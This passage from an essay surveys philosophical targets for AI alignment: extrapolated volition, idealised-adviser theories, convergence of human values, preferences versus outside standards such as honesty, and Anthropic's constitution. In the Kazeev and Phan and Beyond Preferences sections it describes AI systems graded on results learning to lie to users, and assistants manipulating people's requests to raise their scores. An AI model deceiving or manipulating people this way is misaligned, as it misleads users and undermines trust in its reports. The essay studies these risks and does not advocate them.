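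- He knew more, including where the diamond was.
- He thought faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- He were more the person he wished he were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. The machine finds that Fred really hates Steve and has made up the rest. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his volition doesn't include the murder.
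- He had "grown up farther together" with everyone else. People influence each other as they mature, so the machine should not predict what Fred would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The procedure should also count only those parts of Fred that he would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

The third condition goes well beyond Brandt's therapy because it uses a person's ideals as well as facts. This works well for Fred, who wishes he were kinder, but a man who wished he were more ruthless would become more ruthless. Yudkowsky thinks most people have some yearning to be better, but he admits this is only an intuition and calls such reasoning worthless.

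He also describes three ways in which a volition can be hard to act on. It has "spread" if the prediction leaves several answers open. It has "muddle" if it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. It has "distance" to the extent that Fred would struggle to understand it. Fred would accept the point about the diamond at once, but he might need years of education to see the sense of some other conclusions, and he might never understand others.

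### Billions of volitions

The machine then has to combine everybody's volitions and act where they cohere. Volitions cohere when they are fairly clear and predictable, agree strongly, and meet no strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might prevail over a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about, and this matters most for conclusions that nobody alive can understand. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that make no sense to us. Yudkowsky thinks the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

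He had second thoughts about these rules while writing. If they were built in at the start, they might force every later change to be a compromise, including any attempt to get rid of the compromises. So he moved them into a description of a world that people might choose to live in, and limited the first program to working out what humanity would want to run next. His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* describes this as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole species, meaning the settled views that people might reach after thinking everything through.

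The machine is not supposed to force an answer where volitions conflict. If the outcome depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, it leaves the options open. If the prediction is too chaotic, it consults a programmer or shuts down. It may also report that there is nothing humanity wants in the relevant sense. The programmers could then try another plausible definition of "want", but only a few, since trying sixteen would amount to searching for the answer they liked.

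Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect more agreement than current disputes suggest. Many of them rest on factual errors or poor reasoning, which the extrapolation would remove. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. The second reason is less convincing when most people hate the same small group.

He takes seriously the similar possibility that a selfish 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to exclude the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create and torture conscious beings. He refuses to write in a list of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Giving each person a separate machine wouldn't be neutral either, because the rules for how the machines interact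 would be permanent, whereas people deciding collectively could later choose separate machines.

Yudkowsky's main safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the machine. But he sees a problem with this too, because the judge might reject a good future out of shock. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 might be appalled by interracial marriage, and even an abolitionist might wonder whether ending slavery had been wise if it led there. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain something that would horrify us.

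So the reflective target offers less protection against rejection than it seems to. If the machine gets it right, then by definition people will not disapprove of the result after informed and unhurried reflection. But they might hate it at first, want to undo it, and go on hating it until they had changed a great deal. A Last Judge who is horrified by the result has only her present values to help her decide whether the machine has made a mistake or she is prejudiced.

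### Whether one mind can compare all its lives

These proposals assume that each person has a reflective preference for the machine to find. In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel argued that a fully informed adviser may be impossible. To compare two lives fairly, she would have to know what living each one is like, and reading about them isn't enough. But the experience of some lives depends on ignorance of others. In one of Sobel's examples, part of the experience of growing up Amish is not knowing what the outside world offers. An adviser who remembers life as a concert pianist can't experience Amish life as an Amish woman does.

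Perhaps she could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this helps, because she would still need a single point of view from which to take in all those memories and weigh them properly. Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. What people learn from an experience depends on their character, so a timid woman and a bold one would learn different things from the same voyage. To appreciate every life open to her, a person would need traits that can't coexist. Choosing which traits to give her would already influence which life she prefers.

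One reply is that most choices don't require us to remember living very different lives. A smoker can find out whether she would rather vape without remembering life as a nun, for example. This seems right for ordinary decisions, but a powerful optimiser can offer her far stranger lives than any she could otherwise have had, and the objection applies fully to those.

Another reply replaces the single adviser with a person's many possible informed selves. Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, who applied Sobel's objections to Yudkowsky's proposal in 2013, suggested that these selves could bargain or vote, as in a parliament. Dale and Saad also recommend a parliamentary approach to alignment. The machine would then need rules for choosing the members and counting their votes, and those rules can't come from the person's informed preference, because the parliament is meant to determine that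 preference. The machine could also leave a choice open wherever the informed selves disagree. That is safer, but if they disagree about everything important, the target gives the machine very little to do.

### An adviser who is a stranger

Even if a fully informed adviser could exist, she might represent us poorly. Sobel points out that she might see our ordinary lives roughly as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that we would be better off dead.

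In Railton's version of the theory, Lonnie-Plus can't just be indifferent, because he is supposed to consider what he would want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. This defence is only partial, because someone used to perfect knowledge may dread taking Lonnie's place more than anyone else would. Such dread leads Sobel's adviser to prefer death. Rosati thinks an adviser's opinion has authority for a person only if that person, on ordinary reflection, would accept the conditions that make it authoritative. This is close to Yudkowsky's requirement that people be extrapolated as they would wish.

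Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should do only what a friend would readily agree to once it was explained, because people's predictions are too unreliable and they enjoy interfering in other people's lives too much. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky allows a machine to go further because it could predict better and wouldn't share our habit of meddling. It is unclear whether anyone could verify this before switching the machine on.

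David Enoch raised a deeper objection in 2005, asking why anyone should idealise at all. We trust a watch more when it works properly because there is a correct time for it to show. If there is likewise a correct answer about what is good for Lonnie, the adviser is only a good instrument for finding it, and the real target is that answer rather than Lonnie's desires. If there is no such answer, it isn't clear why the desires he would have after years of study count for more than those he would have when drunk.

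Sobel has since defended idealisation by saying that people want things as they really are, not as they mistakenly picture them, so better information serves the original desire. This explains why Fred should get box B and why Lonnie should not get the milk, but not why Fred should get what he would want after decades of growing up with the rest of humanity. By then he may have new desires, and it takes further argument to show that satisfying them would benefit the present Fred.

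### Agreement in ordinary cases

A target for humanity also needs people's reflective preferences to agree. People's moral judgements agree quite widely now, but this may be because the cases are familiar. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, begins with the example of grip strength and arm strength. The two are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arm. Similarly, different measures of happiness put different countries first. Scandinavian countries lead when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they are asked about positive emotions, and African countries when they are asked about meaning.

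A child learns the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a rich man who spends his days surfing with his loving family, and a prisoner in chronic pain. Those cases don't determine which of the three measures the word refers to. Two children could learn different concepts and still give the same answers for years, until someone asked them whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of individual rights all oppose stealing from the poor. But at the extreme, utilitarianism might require us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might require us to spend eternity singing praise in giant jewelled cubes. He admits that the comparison with grip strength fails here, because each side sees the other's outcome as an abomination rather than a second choice. He prefers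 to compare moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track for many stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

The same split can occur within one person. Alexander's own intuitions tell him to follow all the lines at once, so any outcome that perfectly follows just one of them repels him. More reflection may not help, because what he wants no longer exists once the lines separate. He adds that this is a problem only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on our conception of it, since anyone who believes in an independent moral truth can try to follow that.

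Some of his readers cautiously suggested keeping to what several moral views approve of and avoiding what most of them find monstrous. One of these readers observed that this is excellent advice for people who lack the power to remake the world. A powerful optimiser could follow it too, if its builders were willing to give up most of what it could do.

Carlsmith makes the same point about people whose values already seem very close. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They read the same blogs and agree about most policies, but the classical utilitarian's ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's may be empty. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with an endlessly repeated perfect experience, a future Yudkowsky regards as nearly worthless. If they would still want it on reflection,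 the fragility of value implies that their values conflict with Yudkowsky's just as surely as an AI's do.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to drift as it reflects, because reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An agent that made its values consistent could end up with any of countless different sets of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to humans, who also start out with conflicting drives. People resemble each other more than they resemble AIs, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for their values to converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls such convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

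Carlsmith also points out that distrust of other people's reflection extends to our own future selves. If small differences ruin everything, I can't trust anyone with the future except the person I am at this instant, not even myself after reading a book or falling in love. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would produce futures far better than paperclips. He argues that those who rely on convergence should provide evidence for it, but this argument isn't evidence that people would diverge. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he says we could avoid the issue by not building AIs whose long-term goals we would have to be happy to see optimised extremely hard.

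### Whether errors correct themselves

People who disagree about what they want might still come to agree if reflection corrected their mistakes. Wei Dai's "Morality is Scary" (2021) questions whether most people would reflect in the required way. Dai thought that AI researchers picture someone who suspects she is confused about morality and would be glad to find out what she really values. That describes moral philosophers, and perhaps AI researchers. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he argued that most people adopt whatever moral views earn them standing in their group. He later wrote in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* that status games often amplify random aspects of human value, "with frightening results".

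A procedure that extrapolates people's views in the way they wish has a problem when they wish to become more certain of those views. A man who has earned his standing through moral certainty may wish this, and giving him more facts and more time could make him better at arguing for what he already believes.

Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) puts the issue more generally. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same place, just as a marble released anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had argued that AIs that accept correction have a broad basin. He reasoned that even if such an AI has only a rough idea of what its overseer wants, it knows that she wants that idea to improve, so it helps her improve it.

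Wei Dai replied that the overseer may have only a rough version of her own true values. She may give too much weight to the ideology of her time, an error that argument could fix. But she may also dislike hearing arguments against her beliefs, or choose advisers who flatter her, and these faults damage the process that would correct her other errors. An AI that faithfully helped her would then help her stay wrong. She and the AI would reach her true values only if there is a broad basin of attraction around human values too, and he didn't know whether there is one.

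*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* argues optimistically that a machine that learns values will converge on human values if it starts close enough. It defines those values as what we would agree with if we were fully informed, thought clearly and had the benefit of hindsight. These conditions are roughly Yudkowsky's, and the dispute is about whether they pick out a single set of values. If they pick out several, a machine may be very good at converging and still have no single target to converge on.

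One person who replied to Wei Dai guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. Broad principles of good reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular values, and someone with roughly the right principles can use them to find mistakes faster than she makes new ones. Wei Dai asked how likely humanity was to be careful enough to do this, when by his generous estimate three people in the world were working full-time on the problem. More recently, he has said that agreement may require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to answer philosophical questions) convincing enough for everyone to accept.

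Another reply raised the possibility of several stable endpoints. People shape an AI by correcting it, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation learns what to correct. Every step could look reasonable to the people alive at the time, but the process could still end with everybody connected to an electrode that stimulates the brain's pleasure centres, and nobody complaining. The commenter suggested discounting people's approval if changes to their minds had left them unable to survive as hunter-gatherers. This would rule out the electrodes, but not a society of healthy and resourceful fanatics.

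### How narrow the target is

The harm from incomplete convergence depends on how different the futures produced by two fairly good sets of values would be. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse address this in "Better Futures", a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought published in 2025. They conclude that a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best we could feasibly achieve, is a narrow target.

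Part of their argument is that one moral error can waste most of the future's potential value. A rich, free and peaceful civilisation might mistreat digital minds on a vast scale, or be wrong about how many people there should be. If the value of a future is something like the product of several factors, a future that does fairly well on each can still lose most of its possible value. Five factors at 80% of their best level give 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of that value. If four are perfect and the fifth is at 5%, the result is only 5%.

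They also consider how value grows with resources. If twice the resources can do twice as much good, a future is great only if most of the resources within reach are used in close to the best way, and most uses do far less good than the best. If value levels off, a great future might be much easier to achieve, since a modest amount of good would provide nearly all the value possible. But many views of this second kind have versions that are still demanding, such as those on which additional bad things continue to count after the value of good things has levelled off.

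MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people will converge on the right values and also be motivated to act on them. People may learn the moral truth and not care, and if there is no moral truth, they have even less reason to converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in partial convergence combined with trade. Someone who wants to preserve the Earth as it is and someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds could both get nearly everything they want. But trade works badly between groups that want to use the same resources differently, and it gives people a motive to threaten to bring about whatever others most dislike.

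The target is "narrow" relative to the best feasible future. A future with a tenth of that value might still be wonderful by present standards, and the people living in it might not want to change it. Missing the target would then be an enormous loss compared with what was possible, but not a catastrophe that left people worse off than if nobody had switched the machine on. The "Better Futures" argument is therefore a good reason not to hand everything to one imperfect set of values, but a weaker reason to expect people to reject what those values produced.

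### What could count as evidence

Experiments on deliberation come closest to testing whether people's views would converge. In 2019, James Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five political issues, with balanced briefing materials and access to experts. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, and a control group didn't show the same change. But in an earlier experiment in Colorado, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss politics only with people from their own city. The views of the two cities' participants moved further apart. So what people would want after reflecting together may depend heavily on whom they reflect with, which a machine would have to decide.

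Deliberation can also help without producing agreement. Christian List and his colleagues found in 2013 that after deliberating, people were more likely to rank the options along a common scale, such as from least to most government spending, even if they preferred different points on it. This makes it easier to combine their wishes by voting. This kind of coherence is more modest than what Yudkowsky hoped for, but perhaps more realistic.

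Minozzi and Neblo (2025) observe that research on motivated reasoning appears to support a more pessimistic view of such discussions, going back to Plato's Thrasymachus, that talk of reason and justice tends to serve the powerful. People might agree after a debate because everyone learned something or because the most confident people won. An experimenter could partly separate these explanations by giving the same information to many isolated groups with different starting views. If all the groups reached the same view, the information was probably the cause. Even so, a weekend's discussion of taxes is little evidence of what people would want after a thousand years, or what they would think of a universe full of bliss.

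Professional philosophers have reflected on ethics for longer than most people. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, philosophers divided roughly into thirds among theories based on consequences, duties and virtues, yet about three quarters opposed capital punishment. This is the pattern Alexander describes, with more agreement about a familiar case than about the theory behind it. The evidence is imperfect because philosophers are an unusual group and may have agreed before they studied philosophy. Training also doesn't seem to remove simple errors. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's, even when participants had been told to reflect carefully.

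The historical record covers a longer period and far more people. Slavery was once accepted in much of the world and almost everyone now condemns it, but this doesn't show that many societies reached the same conclusion independently. MacAskill, drawing on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, has argued that abolition depended on a particular campaign in Britain and might easily not have happened, and British power then helped to spread it. More recently, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed surveys from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had diverged overall, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression. Neither the spread of abolition nor this divergence settles what people would want on reflection, because wealth, war and fashion also change values. To learn about reflection from history, we would need cases in which separate societies changed their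 minds for similar reasons and without pressure from each other.

AI systems may provide another kind of evidence. One participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* used to think that a machine could become a brilliant strategist without learning anything about morality, but now thinks that, in practice, the most efficient way to become a good strategist involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and finding more coherent versions of them. If AIs trained on very different cultures' writings revised those cultures' moral ideas in the same direction, that would be some evidence for convergence. Agreement among today's models is weaker evidence, since they have mostly learned from the same texts.

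## The view that the target should be a standard outside desire

People might still disagree after reflection, or might agree on something they would now hate. A machine could instead aim at a standard that doesn't depend on what its users want. We already judge many people by such standards. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a cold is doing her job badly, even if the patient still wants them after a careful explanation. Those who favour such a standard for AI have looked for it in the duties of a social role, a short list of requirements that anyone can check, and accounts of what makes human lives go well.

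Most research on aligning AI with human values takes a different approach. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers and found that 79% never defined or described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% didn't say whose values they meant. They chose their sample from papers that cite four well-known works on training models with human feedback, which probably raised the share that relied on preferences.

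### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, challenge four assumptions behind the usual approach:

- People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a single numerical score (a utility function) can represent.
- A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises the expected value of such a score.
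- An AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as far as possible.
- An AI is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Suppose a woman always takes the train when she could fly, and now wants to visit an island that has no railway. If she is afraid of flying, she may want a ferry. If she worries about the climate, she may prefer to stay at home, and if she likes the view, a small plane might suit her. Her past choices fit all three motives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values such as health, honesty and beauty. A machine should therefore treat preferences as evidence about those values, not as something to maximise for its own sake.

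People also can't always weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither life and still not think them equal, since a slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't settle the matter. A utility function has to give each life a number, so an optimiser that used one might push her towards the life with the higher number before she had formed a preference.

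Some decision theorists think that gaps in a person's preferences are irrational because they let other people exploit her. Someone who can't rank staying against leaving might swap staying for leaving, then swap back for a version of staying that costs her £100, which leaves her where she started but £100 poorer. Drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this trap by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down.

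Similar gaps might make a machine safer. Imagine an assistant whose total score is

U = Σ R(sₜ, cₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at time t, cₜ is what the user is asking for, and R is how well the assistant meets that request. It can raise its total by persuading people to ask for things that are easy to provide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an assistant that compares outcomes only when the sequence of requests is the same, so that it has no preference about what people ask for. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

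### The duties of a good assistant

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people who rate chatbots' answers judge them against a standard, because developers ask which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which they would enjoy. A dog show judge can similarly pick the best spaniel even if she prefers cats. Developers call these ratings preferences, but already use them to teach a model the standards of a role.

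The standards depend on the role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant stays unsure about what its user wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences at work are the same as her preferences at home. When she faces a choice like the one about emigrating, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is better. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate them. If she wants to hurt somebody because she is angry, it may try to talk her out of it and may refuse to help.

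Some proponents of this view want everyone affected by an AI system to negotiate its standards. For example, most users might like a model that can write out copyrighted stories. Adding up preferences would favour the users, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. People should also find it easier to agree on rules than on how good every outcome is. Drivers with opposite politics, for instance, can agree to keep to the same side of the road.

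If negotiations fail, developers could use the rules that people would hypothetically agree to, or each group could run its own AI, provided the AI hardly affected anyone outside the group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that disagreement is more dangerous when a system seriously harms others. A powerful optimiser would be such a system, so their proposal suits a world of many limited AIs much better. They prefer that world anyway, because they think no developer would have an incentive to build a single impartial planner, and that such a planner would concentrate too much power. Relying on hypothetical agreement also brings back a problem with reflective preferences, because somebody has to predict what imaginary negotiators would accept.

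Agreed standards can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the usual training methods record people's preferences when developers collect the data, so the model keeps optimising for those preferences while its users change. A negotiated standard has the same problem unless people keep renegotiating it.

### When a whole society wants the wrong thing

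Kazeev and Phan also reject preferences as a target, but they don't trust negotiation either. If the negotiators hold harmful values, the outcome of a fair procedure may simply reflect those values. They think even coherent preferences that a community regards as legitimate often lead societies into dysfunction.

One of their examples is *wasta*, the use of personal connections to get things done. They cite a survey in which about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said getting a job this way was common. Fewer than half of those in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Rich countries have a milder version of this. In Europe, 68% of people agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services.

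Kazeev and Phan explain how such habits last. Where courts are corrupt, an employer who hires a stranger takes a risk, so she hires her cousin. Nobody starts a business that depends on trusting strangers, because everyone expects it to fail. If somebody tries and fails, that confirms the expectation. Values and institutions support each other, and an AI that gave fluent advice on hiring "as people do it here" would strengthen both.

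The mechanism is plausible, but these surveys are weak evidence against human desires in general. People who say that connections are common may hate that they are. Kazeev and Phan call the behaviour a rational adaptation to bad institutions, and say that most people want a fair and prosperous society. If so, each employer's choice makes sense given what others do, and they might all prefer to change together. A machine aimed at what they wanted collectively would try to help them do so.

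Other examples are harder to explain away. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that physical punishment is necessary to bring up a child properly, and large majorities in many countries reject homosexuality. The belief about punishment is partly about facts, so better information might correct it. But the rejection of homosexuality may persist however much information people have, in which case an AI has to side with the majority or overrule it.

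### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan would give every AI what they call a floor. Its objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must pursue this within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They chose these four because each can be checked against something other than approval:

| Requirement | What it means | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
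| Competence | The advice works | Results, by a measure chosen beforehand: whether the business survives or the patient recovers |
| Accuracy | Claims match the facts | Scores for forecasts and for well-judged confidence |
| Honesty | The system doesn't mislead by its own lights | Whether its stated confidence matches its internal probabilities |
| Lawfulness | It doesn't help people to evade predictable, impartial rules | Benchmarks of how uniformly institutions apply their rules |

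The system may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't help without breaking a limit, it can always refuse. When a law requires it to leave something out, as European rules on the "right to be forgotten" may, it should omit as little as possible and disclose the omission where this is legal. If a government requires it to state a falsehood and won't accept silence, its developers must break the limit or leave that country's market.

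Kazeev and Phan want to grade AI systems on results so that flattery isn't rewarded, but they recognise that lies can improve results. Patients who overestimate a treatment are more likely to keep taking it, and a runner who overestimates her chances may train harder for a marathon. A system graded only on results would learn to tell such lies. Subtracting points for dishonesty wouldn't necessarily stop it, because if a finished marathon earned 10 points and a lie lost 4, the system would still lie. Honesty therefore has to be a strict limit, which rules out a lie whatever it would achieve.

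This deals with the most obvious kind of paternalism, in which a machine deceives people for their own good. How to treat true statements that mislead is less clear. Kazeev and Phan forbid "strategically incomplete" answers, yet they let the system choose its emphasis and decide when to reveal things, as an honest doctor would. It is kind for a doctor to delay bad news until the patient's husband arrives, but manipulative to delay it until she has agreed to an operation. Someone has to define that difference in a form that a machine can follow.

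The floor still leaves much to be decided by users' desires. Kazeev and Phan say that the user's goal determines what counts as a good result, so a competent system is one that gets people what they want. If a smoker wants cigarettes, the system must tell her the truth about smoking, but the four requirements don't stop it from finding her the cheapest legal supply. They do allow further safety rules. Without such rules, a society could get what it wanted, with accurate information and within the law, and still regret it.

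The floor also may not exclude all the values they object to. They note that 67 countries criminalise consensual gay sex. A government can apply such a law predictably and impersonally, which meets their definition of the rule of law. They say that lawfulness doesn't oblige an AI to carry out every lawful request, but an AI would need a further principle, such as equal respect, to refuse to help enforce such a law, and people disagree about that principle far more than about accuracy.

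### Flourishing and paternalism

*Positive Alignment* objects to most safety work on the grounds that a system can avoid every prohibited act without doing anyone much good, just as a doctor who never harms a patient may not make her healthier. It proposes AI that remains safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing.

The paper describes four families of theory about what makes a life good, and deliberately doesn't choose between them. They identify well-being with happiness, with satisfied desires, with goods such as friendship and knowledge, or with the exercise of virtues and abilities. According to the paper, these should support each other, as when a person's courage helps her to reach a goal that makes her happy. This is often true of ordinary lives, but a powerful optimiser could produce some of them without the others. Life in Nozick's experience machine might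 be extremely happy but contain no friends or achievements, and the four theories would then lead to different advice.

*Positive Alignment* would measure success partly by whether people grow. An assistant that does a student's homework may please her more than one that teaches her, but leaves her unable to manage alone. The paper suggests following people over long periods to see whether an AI builds their skills or makes them dependent. It also warns against making lives too smooth, since struggle and moral conflict can be part of a good life.

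Someone who wants an answer but gets a lesson has reason to complain. The paper responds that people should choose the kind of help they get. One user may want an assistant that just follows instructions, while another authorises hers to hold her to her long-term goals. The paper calls the second "consented guidance" and contrasts it with experts defining other people's long-term goals for them.

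Consent works well until the user changes her mind. Suppose a smoker tells her assistant on Monday to refuse any request for cigarettes, then orders it to buy some on Friday night. If it obeys, Monday's instruction was useless, but if it refuses, it overrules a competent adult because of what she said earlier. She could have prevented this by saying how long the instruction should last and how she could cancel it, but most people won't do that. *Positive Alignment* raises the question of when a system may resist a person's stated preferences, but leaves it open.

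### What Anthropic asks of Claude

AI companies already have to take a position on this. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses in training its model Claude. *Positive Alignment* describes it as a document of about eighty pages that relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions.

The constitution notes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests but harms their long-term ones, as media designed to hold attention often do. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to be like this. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a friend who cares about them, because Claude makes their lives better and not because they feel compelled to.

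Its test for reliance is whether the person would "endorse on reflection" the way she relies on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can just provide it. The case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to.

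The constitution also treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy. Claude should not tell even white lies, which rules out the helpful deceptions that worry Kazeev and Phan.

Anthropic combines several targets. The rule about lies is a standard outside desire, the test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, and respect for autonomy often means doing what the person asks. The combination seems sensible, but it requires Claude to estimate what a stranger would endorse on reflection, sometimes from a few lines of text. Claude becomes a nuisance if it underestimates how much reliance the person would endorse, and it encourages the dependence Anthropic wants to avoid if it overestimates.

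### An assistant with a different ranking

An assistant can help a person get what she wants without sharing her ranking of the options. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that picks a shortlist for a person to choose from. She has a true ranking but sometimes misjudges it.

In their example, Alice is choosing between three routes, and only the best one is useful to her. She confuses it with the second-best 10% of the time, so by herself she chooses correctly 90% of the time. A map that ranked the routes as she does and offered the top two would leave her chances at 90%, because those are the two she confuses. If it offered the best and the worst instead, she would always choose correctly.

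Song and colleagues prove that when only one option has value to the user, the ideal assistant ranks that option first and the rest in the reverse of her order. The worst assistant ranks her favourite last. More generally, an assistant helps her by disagreeing about the options she values least and harms her by ranking her favourite below a worse option.

It also matters how badly she judges. Suppose the three options are worth 10, 8 and 0 to her. A careful chooser picks the best 90% of the time when the alternative is close, and always when it is worthless. An erratic one picks the best 50% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. On average, they get:

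| | Shortlist of best and second-best | Shortlist of best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Careful chooser | 9.8 | 10 |
| Erratic chooser | 9 | 6 |

A careful chooser benefits when the best option is offered beside an obviously bad one, but an erratic chooser needs both options to be good because she may take either. Song and colleagues find the same pattern in two standard models of noisy choice. An assistant's ranking some options differently from the person helps when she is fairly accurate and one option is far better than those they disagree about. It hurts when she is very inaccurate or when those options are all nearly as good as the best.

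This result gives limited support to a standard outside desire, because it still measures success by the person's own true ranking. It does show that copying someone's ranking is different from serving it. But the assistant helps Alice by hiding an option from her, and she can't correct it if it is wrong about her favourite. It needs to know her true ranking at least as well as she does, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't learn this from her choices alone.

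One assistant may also serve people who want different things. If 99% of users rank the options one way and 1% rank them the opposite way, the shortlist with the greatest total benefit suits the 99% and can leave the others worse off than choosing unaided would. Song and colleagues show that a little randomness in the shortlist sometimes helps everyone, because the few who want an unusual option will usually take it when it appears and the rest will usually ignore it.

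### Who chooses the standard

An outside standard gives power to whoever writes it. Chinese law, for example, requires generative AI to conform to "core socialist values" as the Communist Party defines them. That standard is independent of what a particular user wants, but its independence is little reason to adopt it.

Kazeev and Phan reply that training on preferences isn't democratic either, because it reflects whichever raters a company could afford to hire. They would publish the floor with reasons, number its versions, and let communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They also say, correctly, that a legitimate procedure doesn't guarantee a good result, since majorities have often supported discrimination. But excellent rules can still come from an illegitimate procedure, and a person may reasonably object to living under them if she had no part in making them.

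*Positive Alignment* favours many centres of authority, with communities adapting shared models to their own values. It also describes attempts to consult the public. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic had about a thousand people draft principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide and changed parts of its own rules where they differed from the public's views. But OpenAI made the final decision, and it rejected some proposals, including custom political content and erotica, because it thought them too risky.

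The standard may also be culturally partial. Kazeev and Phan concede that their defence of the floor comes from a particular tradition. But they think the floor is distinctive because people can check an answer's accuracy against reality, whereas they can check the popularity of an opinion about gender roles only by asking other people. *Positive Alignment* is more doubtful, and says that any choice of target includes a cultural point of view that many people will find harmful. It notes that some cultures explicitly denounce individual agency and free thinking.

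Both can be right, because an objective test for a standard is not a reason to adopt it. One could count precisely how many cathedrals a machine had built without showing that it ought to build them. Kazeev and Phan still need to explain why honesty should limit what an AI does for people who would rather have comfort.

### Whether the standard is just another desire

Part of their explanation is that the floor expresses what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would like to have. On this reading, the floor is a reflective preference after all, and people's aspirations could change.

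Kazeev and Phan give a different reason when they compare the floor with coherent extrapolated volition. Accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal, so it makes sense to want them whatever else you want. They compare these to John Rawls's primary goods, such as rights and income, which are useful in nearly any plan of life. But this is an argument about means, and a tyrant would also benefit from an accurate and competent planner. He might benefit more if the planner deceived his subjects.

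If idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception, a machine that followed our extrapolated volition would deceive us, but one built on the floor would refuse. That refusal can't be defended as what people would want on reflection, since in this case they wouldn't want it. Kazeev and Phan could still defend it as a precaution, because developers can test a system's honesty today but can't test a prediction of what humanity would want after centuries of thought. That seems a good reason to build machines this way now, but it doesn't show that honesty matters more than everything people might come to want.

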